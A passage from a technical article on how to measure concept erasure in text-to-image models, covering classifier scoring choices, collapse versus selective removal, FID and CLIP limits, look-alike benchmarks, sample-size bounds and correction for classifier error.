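| English springer | Clumber spaniel 315, English setter 160, Blenheim spaniel 45, Border collie 39 |
| Garbage truck | moving van 244, fire engine 188, ambulance 97, school bus 33 |
| French horn | bassoon 327, trombone 210, oboe 199, saxophone 38 |
| Church | monastery 445, bell cote 274, dome 134, library 17 |
| Cassette player | Polaroid camera 78, loudspeaker 51, typewriter keyboard 19, projector 9 |

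These counts aren't false-alarm rates, because they cover ten guesses instead of five. The table also gives the share of springer pictures in which the classifier lists "Clumber spaniel", but to judge a replacement we need the share of Clumber spaniel pictures in which it lists "English springer". The two shares can differ a lot, because a classifier's confusions don't have to be symmetric.

In the same paper's synonym check, when the unedited model drew Welsh springer spaniels, the classifier's first guess was "English springer" for 2.5% of the pictures, and its first five guesses included that label for 72.5%. An edit that only replaced every English springer with a Welsh one would therefore have a success rate of 97.5% on the first guess and 27.5% on the first five. For a user who wanted that replacement, Top-1 would be nearly right, but Top-5 would greatly understate the edit's success.

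Top-5 scoring can also inflate retained accuracy. If erasing some other object made the model draw Welsh springers for the prompt "English springer", Top-5 would still count 72.5% of the pictures as English springers, while Top-1 would show that the model had lost the breed.

False alarms are rare when the new picture is unrelated to the target. Pham and colleagues added random noise to the unedited model's text vectors, and little of the prompt can have remained at the highest noise ratio. The figures are percentages of pictures.

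| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player, Top-1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cassette player, Top-5 | 97 | 100 | 74 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| Church, Top-1 | 86 | 80 | 75 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Church, Top-5 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 54 | 4 | 2 |

At a ratio of 1.0, Top-5 scoring detects a cassette player in none of the pictures and a church in 2%. Top-5 therefore carries little risk when the erased object is replaced by landscapes or plain backgrounds. It is riskier with methods such as AGE, which are designed to replace the object with a closely related one.

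The cassette player rows also show why Top-5 scoring is useful. Under Top-1, the classifier rarely recognizes cassette players even before noise is added, so the noise can barely lower the score. Under Top-5, the score falls gradually, much as it does for churches.

### Chance and classifiers with few labels

Five guesses also give a label more opportunities to appear by accident. Let the classifier have $L$ labels. For every picture, exactly $k$ of them are among the first $k$ guesses. Take any fixed set of pictures and let $a_k(c)$ be the share in which label $c$ is among the first $k$. Averaging over all the labels gives

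$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L} a_k(c) = \frac{k}{L}.$$

This holds for any classifier and any pictures. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the chance level is 0.1% for the first guess and 0.5% for the first five, both too small to matter in most comparisons.

The chance level is an average over labels, so a single label can fall below it. If the classifier had picked five labels at random for each of the 10,000 pictures from UCE's edited models, it would have listed the target about 50 times. UCE's ESR-5 was 100%, so the actual count was close to zero. A label can also be well above the chance level when its object isn't in the pictures, as "English springer" can be for pictures of other spaniels.

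Top-5 scoring would be nearly useless with a classifier that had only ten labels, because every picture would count as containing five of the ten objects. The chance level would be 50%, compared with 10% for the first guess alone. Even a perfect edit would have an ESR-5 of around 50%, unless its pictures happened to make the classifier more or less likely to guess the target.

This matters for the tests by Lu and colleagues, whose appendix describes their ResNet-50 as pretrained on Imagenette, which has ten classes. That is probably a mistake, because their main text mentions an ImageNet classifier and one of their ten objects is an airliner, which is not an Imagenette class.

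The baseline supports the same reading, because their unedited model scores 78.0%, almost exactly what other groups get on the first guess with 1,000 labels. A classifier with ten very different labels should score far higher, because it couldn't mislabel images as "tape player" or "monastery". Lu and colleagues also report mainly Top-1, so with 1,000 labels chance has almost no effect on their results.

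### Top-5 or merged labels

Top-5 and label merging both deal with the classifier that recognises a cassette player and calls it a tape player. Merging accepts other names for the object, which the tester picks in advance. Top-5 accepts only the original name but lets up to four other labels rank above it, whatever they are. The two rules disagree on many pictures:

| Picture | Is the target there? | Top-1 | Top-1, merged labels | Top-5 |
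|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player, with "tape player" ranked first | yes | missed | found | found |
| Church behind a school bus, with "school bus" ranked first | yes | missed | missed | found |
| Welsh springer in place of an English springer | no | correct | correct | usually a false alarm |
| Plain background in place of a church | no | correct | correct | nearly always correct |

The table assumes that the tester has merged only near-duplicate categories. Merging then corrects one specific error and adds almost no false alarms. It doesn't help detect the church behind the bus, because "bus" and "church" are not near-duplicates. Top-5 scoring detects both missed objects, but it also counts closely related objects as the target.

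Merged labels and Top-5 can disagree in either direction. If "tape player" ranks first and "cassette player" sixth, the object counts as present with merged labels and absent with Top-5. If "radio" ranks first and "cassette player" fourth, the object counts as absent with merged labels and present with Top-5. In practice, the object counts as present more often with Top-5. Averaged over the ten Imagenette classes, the unedited model scores 78.0% on the first guess, 85.9% with the merged labels of Zhang and colleagues, and 97.6% on the first five.

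For the target object, merging overlapping categories makes their test harder to pass than plain Top-1, but counting only the first guess nearly always makes it easier to pass than Top-5.

For a test with Imagenette objects, the classifier's first guess, scored with merged labels, seems the better main measure, because merging repairs the one clear fault in the label list without affecting legitimate replacements. Top-5 is still worth reporting alongside it, because the same classifier run provides both scores and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the pictures.

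### What the newest papers count

Papers from 2026 differ in which count they use. Zhang and colleagues use Top-1 with merged labels, while Pham and colleagues report both Top-1 and Top-5. *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) uses only Top-5 for both the erased and the retained classes, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

While the model generates a picture, EGLOCE repeatedly adjusts the unfinished image to lower its CLIP match with the target and raise its match with the prompt. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and can run on top of other methods. Ahn and colleagues tested it on four of them, with church and English springer as the targets.

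ESD on its own left the church detectable in 70% of the pictures and the English springer in none. Because these are Top-5 figures, the zero is strong evidence that the springer is gone. The 70% is harder to interpret, since it may include monasteries and other church-like buildings. All the erased accuracies are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each was measured on only about ten pictures.

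With a lenient count and easy objects, the retained accuracies are all close to 100%. Of the 16 results, 11 are exactly 100%, and none is below 93%. ESD scores 100% with either target erased. In the original ESD experiment, which counted first guesses, the model with churches erased scored only 71.6% on the other nine classes. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but when every method scores close to 100%, the test can't rank them by how well they preserve other objects.

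Ahn and colleagues conclude that their method removes objects better than existing approaches in almost all cases. In their results, adding it lowered the erased accuracy in three of the eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the other five, three of which were already at zero.

### Confidence scores

Any cut-off discards information about the size of the score. A label that ranks second with a score of 0.34 and one that ranks fifth with a score of 0.01 both count as absent under Top-1 and present under Top-5, although the first picture may show a real springer and the second may show an obvious Clumber spaniel. The "Confident Score" of Bui and colleagues preserves this difference by averaging the scores themselves. $CS_k(c)$ denotes this average for label $c$, with a zero for every picture in which $c$ is outside the first $k$ guesses.

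This measure depends much less on the choice between one guess and five. A label in second place can score at most 0.5, because the label above it scores at least as much and the total is 1. By the same reasoning, a label in fifth place can score at most 0.2. Hence

$$CS_5(c) - CS_1(c) \le \tfrac{1}{2}B(c).$$

For AGE with the ChatGPT list, where $B$ averages 0.418 over the five targets, the two confidence scores can differ by at most 0.21. If most of the runners-up had scores near 0.01, the difference would be close to zero, which would suggest false alarms. Runner-up scores of 0.3 or 0.4 would suggest that much of the object was still there.

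Bui and colleagues write that the measure gives a higher score to a model with more low-confidence pictures than to one with fewer high-confidence pictures, but this isn't true in general. If 50 pictures out of 100 score 0.2 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.10. If only 20 score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.18.

Lu and colleagues record confidence differently, averaging the score only over the pictures in which the label appears among the top guesses. This average doesn't reflect how often the label appears. Suppose an edit reduces the hits from 90 pictures in 100, with an average score of 0.8, to five pictures with an average of 0.9. The average over all the pictures, counting misses as zero, falls from 0.72 to 0.045, while the average over the hits rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Someone who used the second average to measure erasure would wrongly conclude that the edit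 had made things worse.

On retained classes, confidence scores can show damage that Top-5 misses. Bui and colleagues erased the NetFive objects one at a time and measured the effect on the others. By Top-5, most of the damage was confined to close relatives of the erased object. The pattern was less pronounced by Top-1, and they acknowledge that the other measures still detect weak effects on more distant objects. If the classifier's score for a golf ball drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the image still counts as a hit under both Top-1 and Top-5, even though it has changed.

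Softmax makes the confidence scores for all categories sum to 1, so the score for "church" falls when the picture also contains a bus. Nor does a score of 0.34 mean that the classifier is right 34% of the time. Confidence scores are most useful for checking the gap between Top-1 and Top-5 results, when compared with the unedited model's scores on the same prompts.

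## Telling removal from general damage

A church classifier detects only whether a picture shows a church. If an edit damages the model so badly that it generates nothing but coloured noise, its pictures contain no churches, so the edit counts as a complete success under both Top-1 and Top-5 scoring.

### Full marks for a broken model

Suppose an edited model returns the same grey rectangle for every prompt. An ImageNet classifier would rank its labels the same way each time, so with Top-5 scoring the model would have an ESR of 100% for the 995 of 1,000 ImageNet classes outside the top five. The failure shows up in retained accuracy, because the classifier wouldn't recognize a golf ball in the grey rectangle when the prompt asks for one.

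Bui and colleagues tested a similar case when they erased all 25 NetFive objects at once and checked 75 other ImageNet classes. They chose 25 of these classes because they were similar to the erased objects, and the other 50 were unrelated, such as birds, furniture and fruit. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show the average Top-5 accuracy for each group of classes.

| Model | ESR-1 | PSR-1 | Similar classes, Top-5 | Unrelated classes, Top-5 |
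|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.2 | 83.1 | 97.6 | 96.3 |
| ESD | 90.6 | 56.3 | 61.2 | 77.5 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AGE | 84.7 | 74.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 |

UCE has a perfect erasing score, but the edited model can no longer draw anything that the classifier recognises.

UCE is much less destructive when it erases a single object. When Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) used it to erase one object at a time in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, accuracy on unrelated objects stayed at 99% of the unedited model's. In the five-class test by Bui and colleagues, UCE's PSR-1 was already down to 23.4%. The experiments use different classifiers and objects, but a good result on one object clearly doesn't predict how UCE performs when it erases 25.

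The same erasure method can also destroy one generator and hardly affect another. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) erased the ten Imagenette classes from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. UCE and RECE, a closely related formula method, both had an erased accuracy of zero, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the collapse of the edited models. Their own method left 8.15%, which would rank third on erased accuracy alone but was the lowest of any method that left the model working. On FLUX, UCE with the same ten targets left the objects recognisable in 77% of the pictures, compared with 89% before the edit.

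The same group had seen the collapse in an earlier paper, *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which erased 50 ImageNet classes at once from Stable Diffusion. UCE and RECE scored 0% on all 50. ScaPre, the paper's own formula method, scored between 0% and 19.2%, depending on the class. Scores of 0% on every class don't prove that a model has collapsed, but they are a good reason to look at the images.

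### Partial removal

An edit can also count as removing an object when it has removed only part of it. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD sometimes removed a church's cross but left the church. After the church edit, the classifier recognised a church in 271 of 500 pictures, down from 369. Parachutes sometimes lost only their ribs, and the number recognised fell from 490 to 119.

The classifier recognises 98 fewer churches than before. Some of these 98 pictures may still show an ordinary church that the classifier ranks as "monastery" or "dome" first only because its cross is missing. They count as successful removals, although a person would still see a church. Their number depends on how heavily the classifier relies on the missing detail, which the score doesn't measure.

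Retained accuracy can't reveal it either. The church edit did the least damage to other classes of all ten ESD edits, as one might expect from an edit that changed little. The tester has to check pictures of the target itself. A church without its cross will probably still have "church" among the classifier's first five guesses, so a large gap between Top-1 and Top-5 is a warning. It also helps to compare a sample of the pictures the classifier scored as free of churches with the unedited model's pictures from the same starting noise. The two often share a background, which makes it easier to see what the edit removed.

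### Unrelated classes and look-alikes

Retained accuracy depends on which classes the tester retains. A test on unrelated classes can detect a collapse but can miss damage to classes closely related to the target. A test that retains only the easily distinguished Imagenette classes has this weakness.

When Bui and colleagues erased only the English springer, Top-5 accuracy fell sharply on the other four dog breeds in NetFive but hardly changed for nearly all the vehicles, instruments, buildings and devices. The pattern was similar in the test with 25 erased objects, where ESD lost about 36 percentage points on the similar classes and 19 on the unrelated ones, while AGE lost about 10 and 3.

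However, similarity is hard to judge in advance. Bui and colleagues chose similar classes using ImageNet's hierarchy and web searches. For the erased dog breeds, they chose the Chihuahua, Tibetan mastiff, red fox, white wolf and hyena, and ESD still scored 94.4% on these. For the erased devices, they chose classes such as laptops, televisions and mobile phones, and ESD's score fell from 92.0% to 21.6%. Testing only the animals would have suggested that ESD leaves similar classes intact.

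The classes "bell cote" and "oboe" lost accuracy whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The unedited model was already poor at generating both, with a Top-5 accuracy of roughly 60% to 80%. When asked for an oboe, it sometimes generated a man with no oboe.

A low baseline may be enough to explain this. By the same calculation as for the cassette player, an edit that lowers a label's margin over its strongest rival by half a standard deviation reduces a class's accuracy from 60% to 40%, but from 99% only to 97%. Classes the model draws poorly are therefore sensitive indicators of general damage, but a larger fall in their accuracy is weak evidence that the edit harmed them more than other classes.

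### FID and CLIP score

Most papers also measure the general quality of the edited model's pictures. They usually generate about 30,000 pictures from captions in the COCO collection, which describe everyday scenes, and report two numbers.

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the generated pictures with real photographs. An image network called Inception turns every picture into a vector. Let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the mean and covariance of the vectors for the real photographs, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ the same for the generated pictures. Then

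$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower is better, and the distance is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

The CLIP score is the average cosine between CLIP's vectors for each picture and its caption, usually multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

Both measures detect a collapse, as in the SDXL test, where UCE raised the FID from 11.92 to 37.42 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.62 to 22.34. They are much less sensitive to the loss of particular objects, because few everyday captions mention a French horn or a tench. When Bui and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes with UCE, the FID rose only from 16.1 to 19.1, but PSR-1 on the five retained classes fell by more than two thirds.

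FID also doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so it wouldn't change if a model's images were shuffled among the captions. An edit can even improve FID, which fell from 14.50 to 13.68 when Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity. They suggest that this is because the COCO photographs contain no nudity, so the edited model's images resemble them more closely.

Comparing FIDs from different papers is risky. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the model away from unsafe images during generation, had an FID of 18.76 at its strongest setting in its own paper and 25.29 when Gandikota and colleagues measured it. That gap is larger than most differences between erasure methods.

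A high CLIP score doesn't mean that a picture looks real. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, real photographs scored slightly lower (0.1561, before multiplying by 100) than the unedited model's pictures (0.1592). The scale is also misleading because useless pictures score well above zero. The model collapsed after UCE erased 50 classes, but its CLIP score only fell from 31.43 to 22.23, which could be misread as keeping 70% of its quality.

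### ImageNet-Confuse5

Deng and colleagues built a test around look-alikes, ImageNet-Confuse5. It has five groups of five ImageNet classes, and in each group the edit should remove two and keep three:

| Group | Remove | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | golden retriever, Labrador retriever | German shepherd, Chesapeake Bay retriever, pug |
| Cats | tabby, tiger cat | Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cat |
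| Fruit | orange, lemon | pomegranate, fig, Granny Smith |
| Boats | yawl, lifeboat | speedboat, catamaran, schooner |
| Balls | soccer ball, volleyball | tennis, rugby and ping-pong ball |

Let $A$ be the accuracy on the ten targets and $P$ the accuracy on the 15 look-alikes, both in per cent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of $100 - A$ and $P$:

$$\frac{2(100 - A)P}{(100 - A) + P}.$$

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a collapsed model can't make up for lost look-alikes with perfect removal.

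| Model | Targets ($A$) | Look-alikes ($P$) | Combined score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.9 | 86.6 | 27.2 | 31.43 |
| MACE | 76.4 | 78.6 | 36.3 | 30.98 |
| ESD | 55.6 | 57.7 | 50.2 | 29.78 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 28.04 |
| ScaPre | 5.8 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 30.15 |

UCE has the lowest accuracy on the targets and the worst combined score. Its CLIP score is 11% below the unedited model's, which is more than a third of the way down to the collapsed model's 22.23.

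Middling scores are harder to interpret. ESD's score is nearly twice the unedited model's, yet ESD lost 28.3 points on the targets and 28.9 on the look-alikes, so its damage wasn't selective. Equal losses raise $100 - A$ by as much as they lower $P$, so the sum of the two stays at 102.7. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which for a fixed sum is highest when the two are equal. An edit that made the model equally worse at all 25 classes could therefore raise the combined score from 27.2 to about 51. Only scores above that level are evidence of selective removal, and only ScaPre scores that high.

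ESD's losses are also surprisingly even across classes. It lost between 24 and 30 points on each of the 25, whereas in the same paper's Imagenette test, its accuracy on the erased class ranged from 4.9% for cassette players to 79.5% for English springers. MACE's losses on Confuse5 are just as even, between about 6 and 9 points. It would be worth having another group repeat the test before concluding that the older methods can't tell targets from look-alikes.

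ScaPre's losses also varied around its average. It lost 33 points on ping-pong balls and 24 on tennis balls, but less than two on German shepherds. The three retained ball categories account for about half of its total loss on look-alikes.

Confuse5 has no unrelated classes, so it alone can't show whether UCE damaged only classes close to the targets or the whole model. The CLIP score suggests that the damage was general, but accuracy on a few unrelated classes would have been a more direct check.

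### Why look-alikes are the hardest case

Suppose the edit should remove Labrador retrievers and keep Chesapeake Bay retrievers. The tester asks the edited model for a Chesapeake, and the classifier labels the picture "Labrador retriever". The classifier may have mistaken a good picture of a Chesapeake for a Labrador. Or the model may have drawn a Labrador, in which case the edit has damaged a retained class and failed to remove the target. Both cases count as one miss in retained accuracy, and neither affects erased accuracy, because the prompt didn't ask for a Labrador.

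This ambiguity rarely arises with unrelated classes. A classifier rarely mistakes a golf ball for something else, so if accuracy on golf balls falls from 98% to 60%, the images have almost certainly got worse.

Comparing with the unedited model corrects for the classifier's usual mistakes only if the edit doesn't make them more common. Suppose the edit makes a Chesapeake Bay retriever's coat slightly paler. A breeder would still recognise the dog, but the classifier may now label it "Labrador retriever". Top-1 scoring, the stricter test for retained classes, counts this change as damage. Merging the retriever labels would avoid that, but it would also hide a real loss of the breed.

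The wrong labels are more informative than the accuracy. If the classifier labels most of the newly misclassified images "bubble", "shower curtain" or similar, the model has stopped drawing dogs. If it labels them as breeds it already confused with the target breed before the edit, someone has to look at the images.

A check of the classifier can miss the difficult cases, as Wang and colleagues' check did. They scored pictures with CLIP, which chose among 65 names. On 500 test pictures of their five targets (dogs, cats, bears, horses and castles), CLIP found 97.0% of the objects, with a false-positive rate of 0.55%. But that test only required CLIP to tell the five targets apart. The look-alike scores depend on distinguishing a mare from a stallion and a citadel from a fortress, which is difficult even for people.

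Wang and colleagues' list of look-alikes also includes things that an edit arguably should remove, such as mares and foals when the target is "horse", or Labradors and beagles when it is "dog". When STEREO erased "dog", accuracy on the look-alikes fell to 1.8% of its original level. They treat this as the most severe damage in their experiments, but someone who wanted a model without dogs would count much of that drop as success.

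### Dividing by the baseline

A retained accuracy of 30% may mean severe damage or hardly any, depending on how well the unedited model did. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each class's accuracy after the edit by its accuracy before the edit and average the ratios over a set $N$ of retained classes:

$$R = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c \in N} \frac{A_{\text{edited}}(c)}{A_{\text{unedited}}(c)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the edit did no measurable harm. They calculate $R$ once for look-alikes and once for unrelated objects.

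STEREO's results show why dividing helps. After it erased "castle", the average accuracy on all the retained objects was 29.4%, and after it erased "cat", it was 27.7%. The two edits look about equally harmful. But the unedited model scored 53.8% on the first set of objects and 85.5% on the second, so the ratios are

$$\frac{29.4}{53.8} \approx 0.55 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{27.7}{85.5} \approx 0.32.$$

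The model without castles kept more than half of its accuracy, while the model without cats kept only a third.

The tester can also use separate ratios for look-alikes and unrelated objects to see what kind of damage an edit did. The table compares STEREO with SEOT, which changes the prompt's text vectors but not the model's weights. The last two columns give $R$ in per cent.

| Edit | Target still found (%) | Look-alikes kept | Unrelated objects kept |
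|---|---|---|---|
| SEOT, castle | 2.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| STEREO, castle | 0.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| STEREO, horse | 0.0 | 14.7 | 27.0 |
| SEOT, horse | 18.5 | 97.1 | 99.0 |

The first three edits have nearly the same erased accuracy, but their effects differ. SEOT removed castles cleanly, STEREO removed castles along with most palaces and fortresses, and STEREO's horse edit damaged the model in general.

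Wang and colleagues also subtract the look-alike figure from the unrelated one and call the result the DamageGap. STEREO's gap is 64 points for castles and only 12 for horses, although the horse edit did far more harm. The horse gap is small because the edit damaged unrelated objects almost as much as look-alikes. The DamageGap therefore means little without both figures.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the baseline is low. Wang and colleagues generated 50 pictures per retained object. If the unedited model gets five right and the edited model gets three, the ratio is 0.6, and the whole drop comes from two pictures. That ratio counts as much in the average as one based on 48 correct pictures. The cassette player has a low Top-1 baseline when labels are unmerged, so it would be a poor choice of retained class.

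Using more pictures would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't make weak and strong classes comparable. In the earlier example, the same disturbance took one class from 60% to 40% and another from 99% to 97%. The ratios are 0.67 and 0.98, so dividing by the baseline still makes the weak class look much more damaged. Testers can limit the problem by keeping only classes that the unedited model draws well and by reporting both accuracies next to each ratio.

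## How many images to score, and how to correct for classifier mistakes

Chance affects every rate in an erasure test because each is estimated from a limited number of images. The classifier's mistakes also affect these rates. Scoring more images reduces the effect of chance, but a classifier that misses 30% of parachutes in 100 images will still miss about 30% in 100,000.

### What chance can do

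Suppose an edited model draws the target in a fraction $p$ of its images for some prompt, and the tester uses new starting noise for each of $N$ images. Even with a perfect classifier, the observed rate varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

and it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$ about 95% of the time. For a true rate of 12%, that means 6.4 percentage points either way with 100 images and 2.8 with 500.

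The formula breaks down when the classifier finds nothing, because putting in an observed rate of zero gives an error of zero. Instead, we can ask how high the true rate could be before an empty result became surprising. The chance of no detections in $N$ images is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a classifier detects the object in none of 100 images, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%. With none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A method with no detections in 100 images therefore isn't clearly better than one with three.

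Published tests differ widely in how many images they use. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 prompt pairs with ten seeds (a seed fixes the starting noise), for 200 combinations per concept. Lu and colleagues used 100 prompts, each with a different seed, apparently for every concept. The bounds in this table assume a perfect classifier and independent images.

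| Test | Images per object | Upper bound after no detections |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | about 10 | 26% |
| Wei and colleagues, object's name | 30 | 9.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 | 3.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | 200 | 1.5% |
| Gandikota and colleagues; Bui and colleagues | 500 | 0.6% |

An average over many objects is more precise than the result for any one of them. Wei and colleagues used 30 images for each of 79 objects, or 2,370 in total, so MACE's rate of 1.4% on plain names corresponds to about 33 detections. That rate is a good estimate for the 79 objects together, but it is weak evidence of whether MACE removed a particular object, such as the toaster.

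Images from the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, because some descriptions suggest the object more strongly than others. If $m$ images share each prompt and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ images are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Wei and colleagues' short descriptions give 150 images per object, from five prompts with 30 images each. With a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), those 150 images would be worth about 22. It would be better to use 150 descriptions with one image each. If the images already exist, the tester can compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole prompts instead of single images.

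### What the plus-or-minus figures describe

In a score such as "20.5 ± 1.5", the "± 1.5" can describe variation between sets of images, between repeated edits or between objects. Variation between sets of images shows how much the same edited model's score would change with new starting noise. Variation between edits shows how much the score would change after training the model again, and variation between objects shows how well a result might carry over to an untested object.

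Zhang and colleagues give a standard deviation for ESD, ConceptPrune and AGE but none for UCE and Double Projections, because those two are deterministic. It's true that both methods produce the same edited weights every time. But the images still depend on the starting noise, so the scores have sampling error like any others. The scores for both methods are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 images per object. If so, Double Projections' 4.0% on churches has a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 9.8%. (This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula when the rate is near zero.)

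The standard deviations for the other methods also seem too small to include random variation between images. AGE's score for cassette players is 24.0 ± 1.0, but with 100 new images per run, differences in starting noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. All eight of AGE's scores above zero show the same pattern. Perhaps the runs reused the same starting noise. ConceptPrune's "0.0 ± 0.0" for the tench doesn't show that the score is certain, since any set of runs without detections has a standard deviation of zero.

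Variation between objects is larger. In the same results, ESD's erased accuracy averages 7.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points across the ten objects, and AGE's averages 9.6%. ESD scored lower than AGE on six objects and higher on four, which is weak evidence that ESD would do better on an eleventh.

Lu and colleagues describe the ± values in their results as standard deviations "across runs". These values can't measure differences between objects, because classifiers recognise French horns far more often than cassette players, and the unedited model's inpainting accuracy of 77.7 ± 1.5 has too small a spread to reflect that. STEREO's 0.0 ± 0.00 on plain prompts probably comes from 1,000 images, 100 for each of ten objects, which would put the upper bound on its average rate at 0.3%. The upper bound for a single object would be 3%.

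### Correcting an observed rate

Let $\theta$ be the share of images that really show the target, $s$ the classifier's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate. The classifier reports the target in a fraction $s$ of the images that show it and a fraction $f$ of those that don't, so the observed rate is

$$r = s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

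Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It has recently become popular for a similar problem, where one language model grades another's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

With an observed rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.12 - 0.02}{0.85 - 0.02} \approx 0.12.$$

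The correction changes almost nothing because the classifier's errors cancel. Out of 1,000 images, about 120 show the object. The classifier misses 18 of these and raises 18 false alarms among the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate of the object at which the errors cancel as $f/(1-s+f)$, which is 11.8% here. The classifier overstates how often the object appears when the true rate is below this value and understates it when the true rate is above.

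With a lower sensitivity, the same observed 12% means something quite different:

| Sensitivity | True rate when the observed rate is 12% and the false-positive rate 2% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10.8% |
| 85% | 12.0% |
| 70% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 20.8% |
| 30% | 35.7% |

For a nearly complete edit, the false-positive rate matters more. With a sensitivity of 85%, an observed rate of 3% corrects to 3.5% if the false-positive rate is zero, 1.2% if it is 2%, and zero if it is 3%. If the observed rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it uses the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers are similar.

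The formula assumes that the sensitivity is higher than the false-positive rate, and that both rates apply to the images being scored. If every edited model has the same error rates, the correction widens the gaps between their scores by a factor of $1/(s-f)$ but can't change their ranking.

The error rates are estimates too, and an interval should allow for that. Suppose people have labelled $m_1$ images that show the object and $m_0$ that don't, separately from the $N$ test images. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

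$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

In the 12% example, with 500 test images and 100 labelled images each with and without the object, the 95% interval is ±4.6 percentage points. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate adds about eight times as much variance as uncertainty about the sensitivity, because most of the test images don't show the object. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling work would call for about 2.7 times as many images without the object as with it. They suggest first running a pilot with ten images of each kind to get rough error rates.

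They also simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of those rates, the ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### A detector that finds almost nothing

The classifier's first guess was "cassette player" for only 5.4% of the unedited model's cassette players in one test. Suppose an edited model still draws a cassette player half the time and the classifier makes no false alarms. Each image then has a 2.7% chance of a detection, and the chance of none in 100 images is

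$$(1 - 0.5 \times 0.054)^{100} \approx 0.065.$$

A model that still draws cassette players in half of its images would therefore have a 6.5% chance of getting a perfect score. Zero detections in 100 images give an upper bound of about 3% on the detection rate, but dividing by 0.054 gives an upper bound of 55% on the true rate. Even with 500 images, that bound is 11%. Merging "cassette player" with "tape player" would help far more than generating more images.

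### Why the error rates can change with the edit

In the original ESD experiment, accuracy on cassette players fell from 15.6% to 0.6%. If we treat 15.6% as the classifier's sensitivity, the corrected rate after the edit is 0.6 / 15.6, or 3.8%. This correction is valid only if the classifier recognises any remaining cassette players as often as it did before the edit.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled images contain the object much more or less often than the test images. However, the classifier must make mistakes at the same rate in both sets, both on images that show the object and on images that don't. An edit can easily change these rates by leaving objects half-removed, smaller or in an unusual style. Wei and colleagues found that classifiers agreed less with human labels on images from edited models.

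Using one pair of error rates for every model can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% on the unedited model's images. In this invented example, method A leaves the remaining objects intact and method B distorts them:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity on its images | 90% | 50% |
| Observed rate | 19.6% | 16.4% |
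| Corrected with the unedited model's error rates | 20.0% | 16.4% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 20.0% | 30.0% |

Method B is worse, but it looks better until the tester measures its sensitivity separately.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when one language model graded the answers of two others. On biology questions, the difference between the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Fiedler shows that the bias from shared error rates grows as this difference shrinks, and recommends measuring the difference for each model. For erasure, that means labelling some images from every edited model.

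### Labelling a sample by hand

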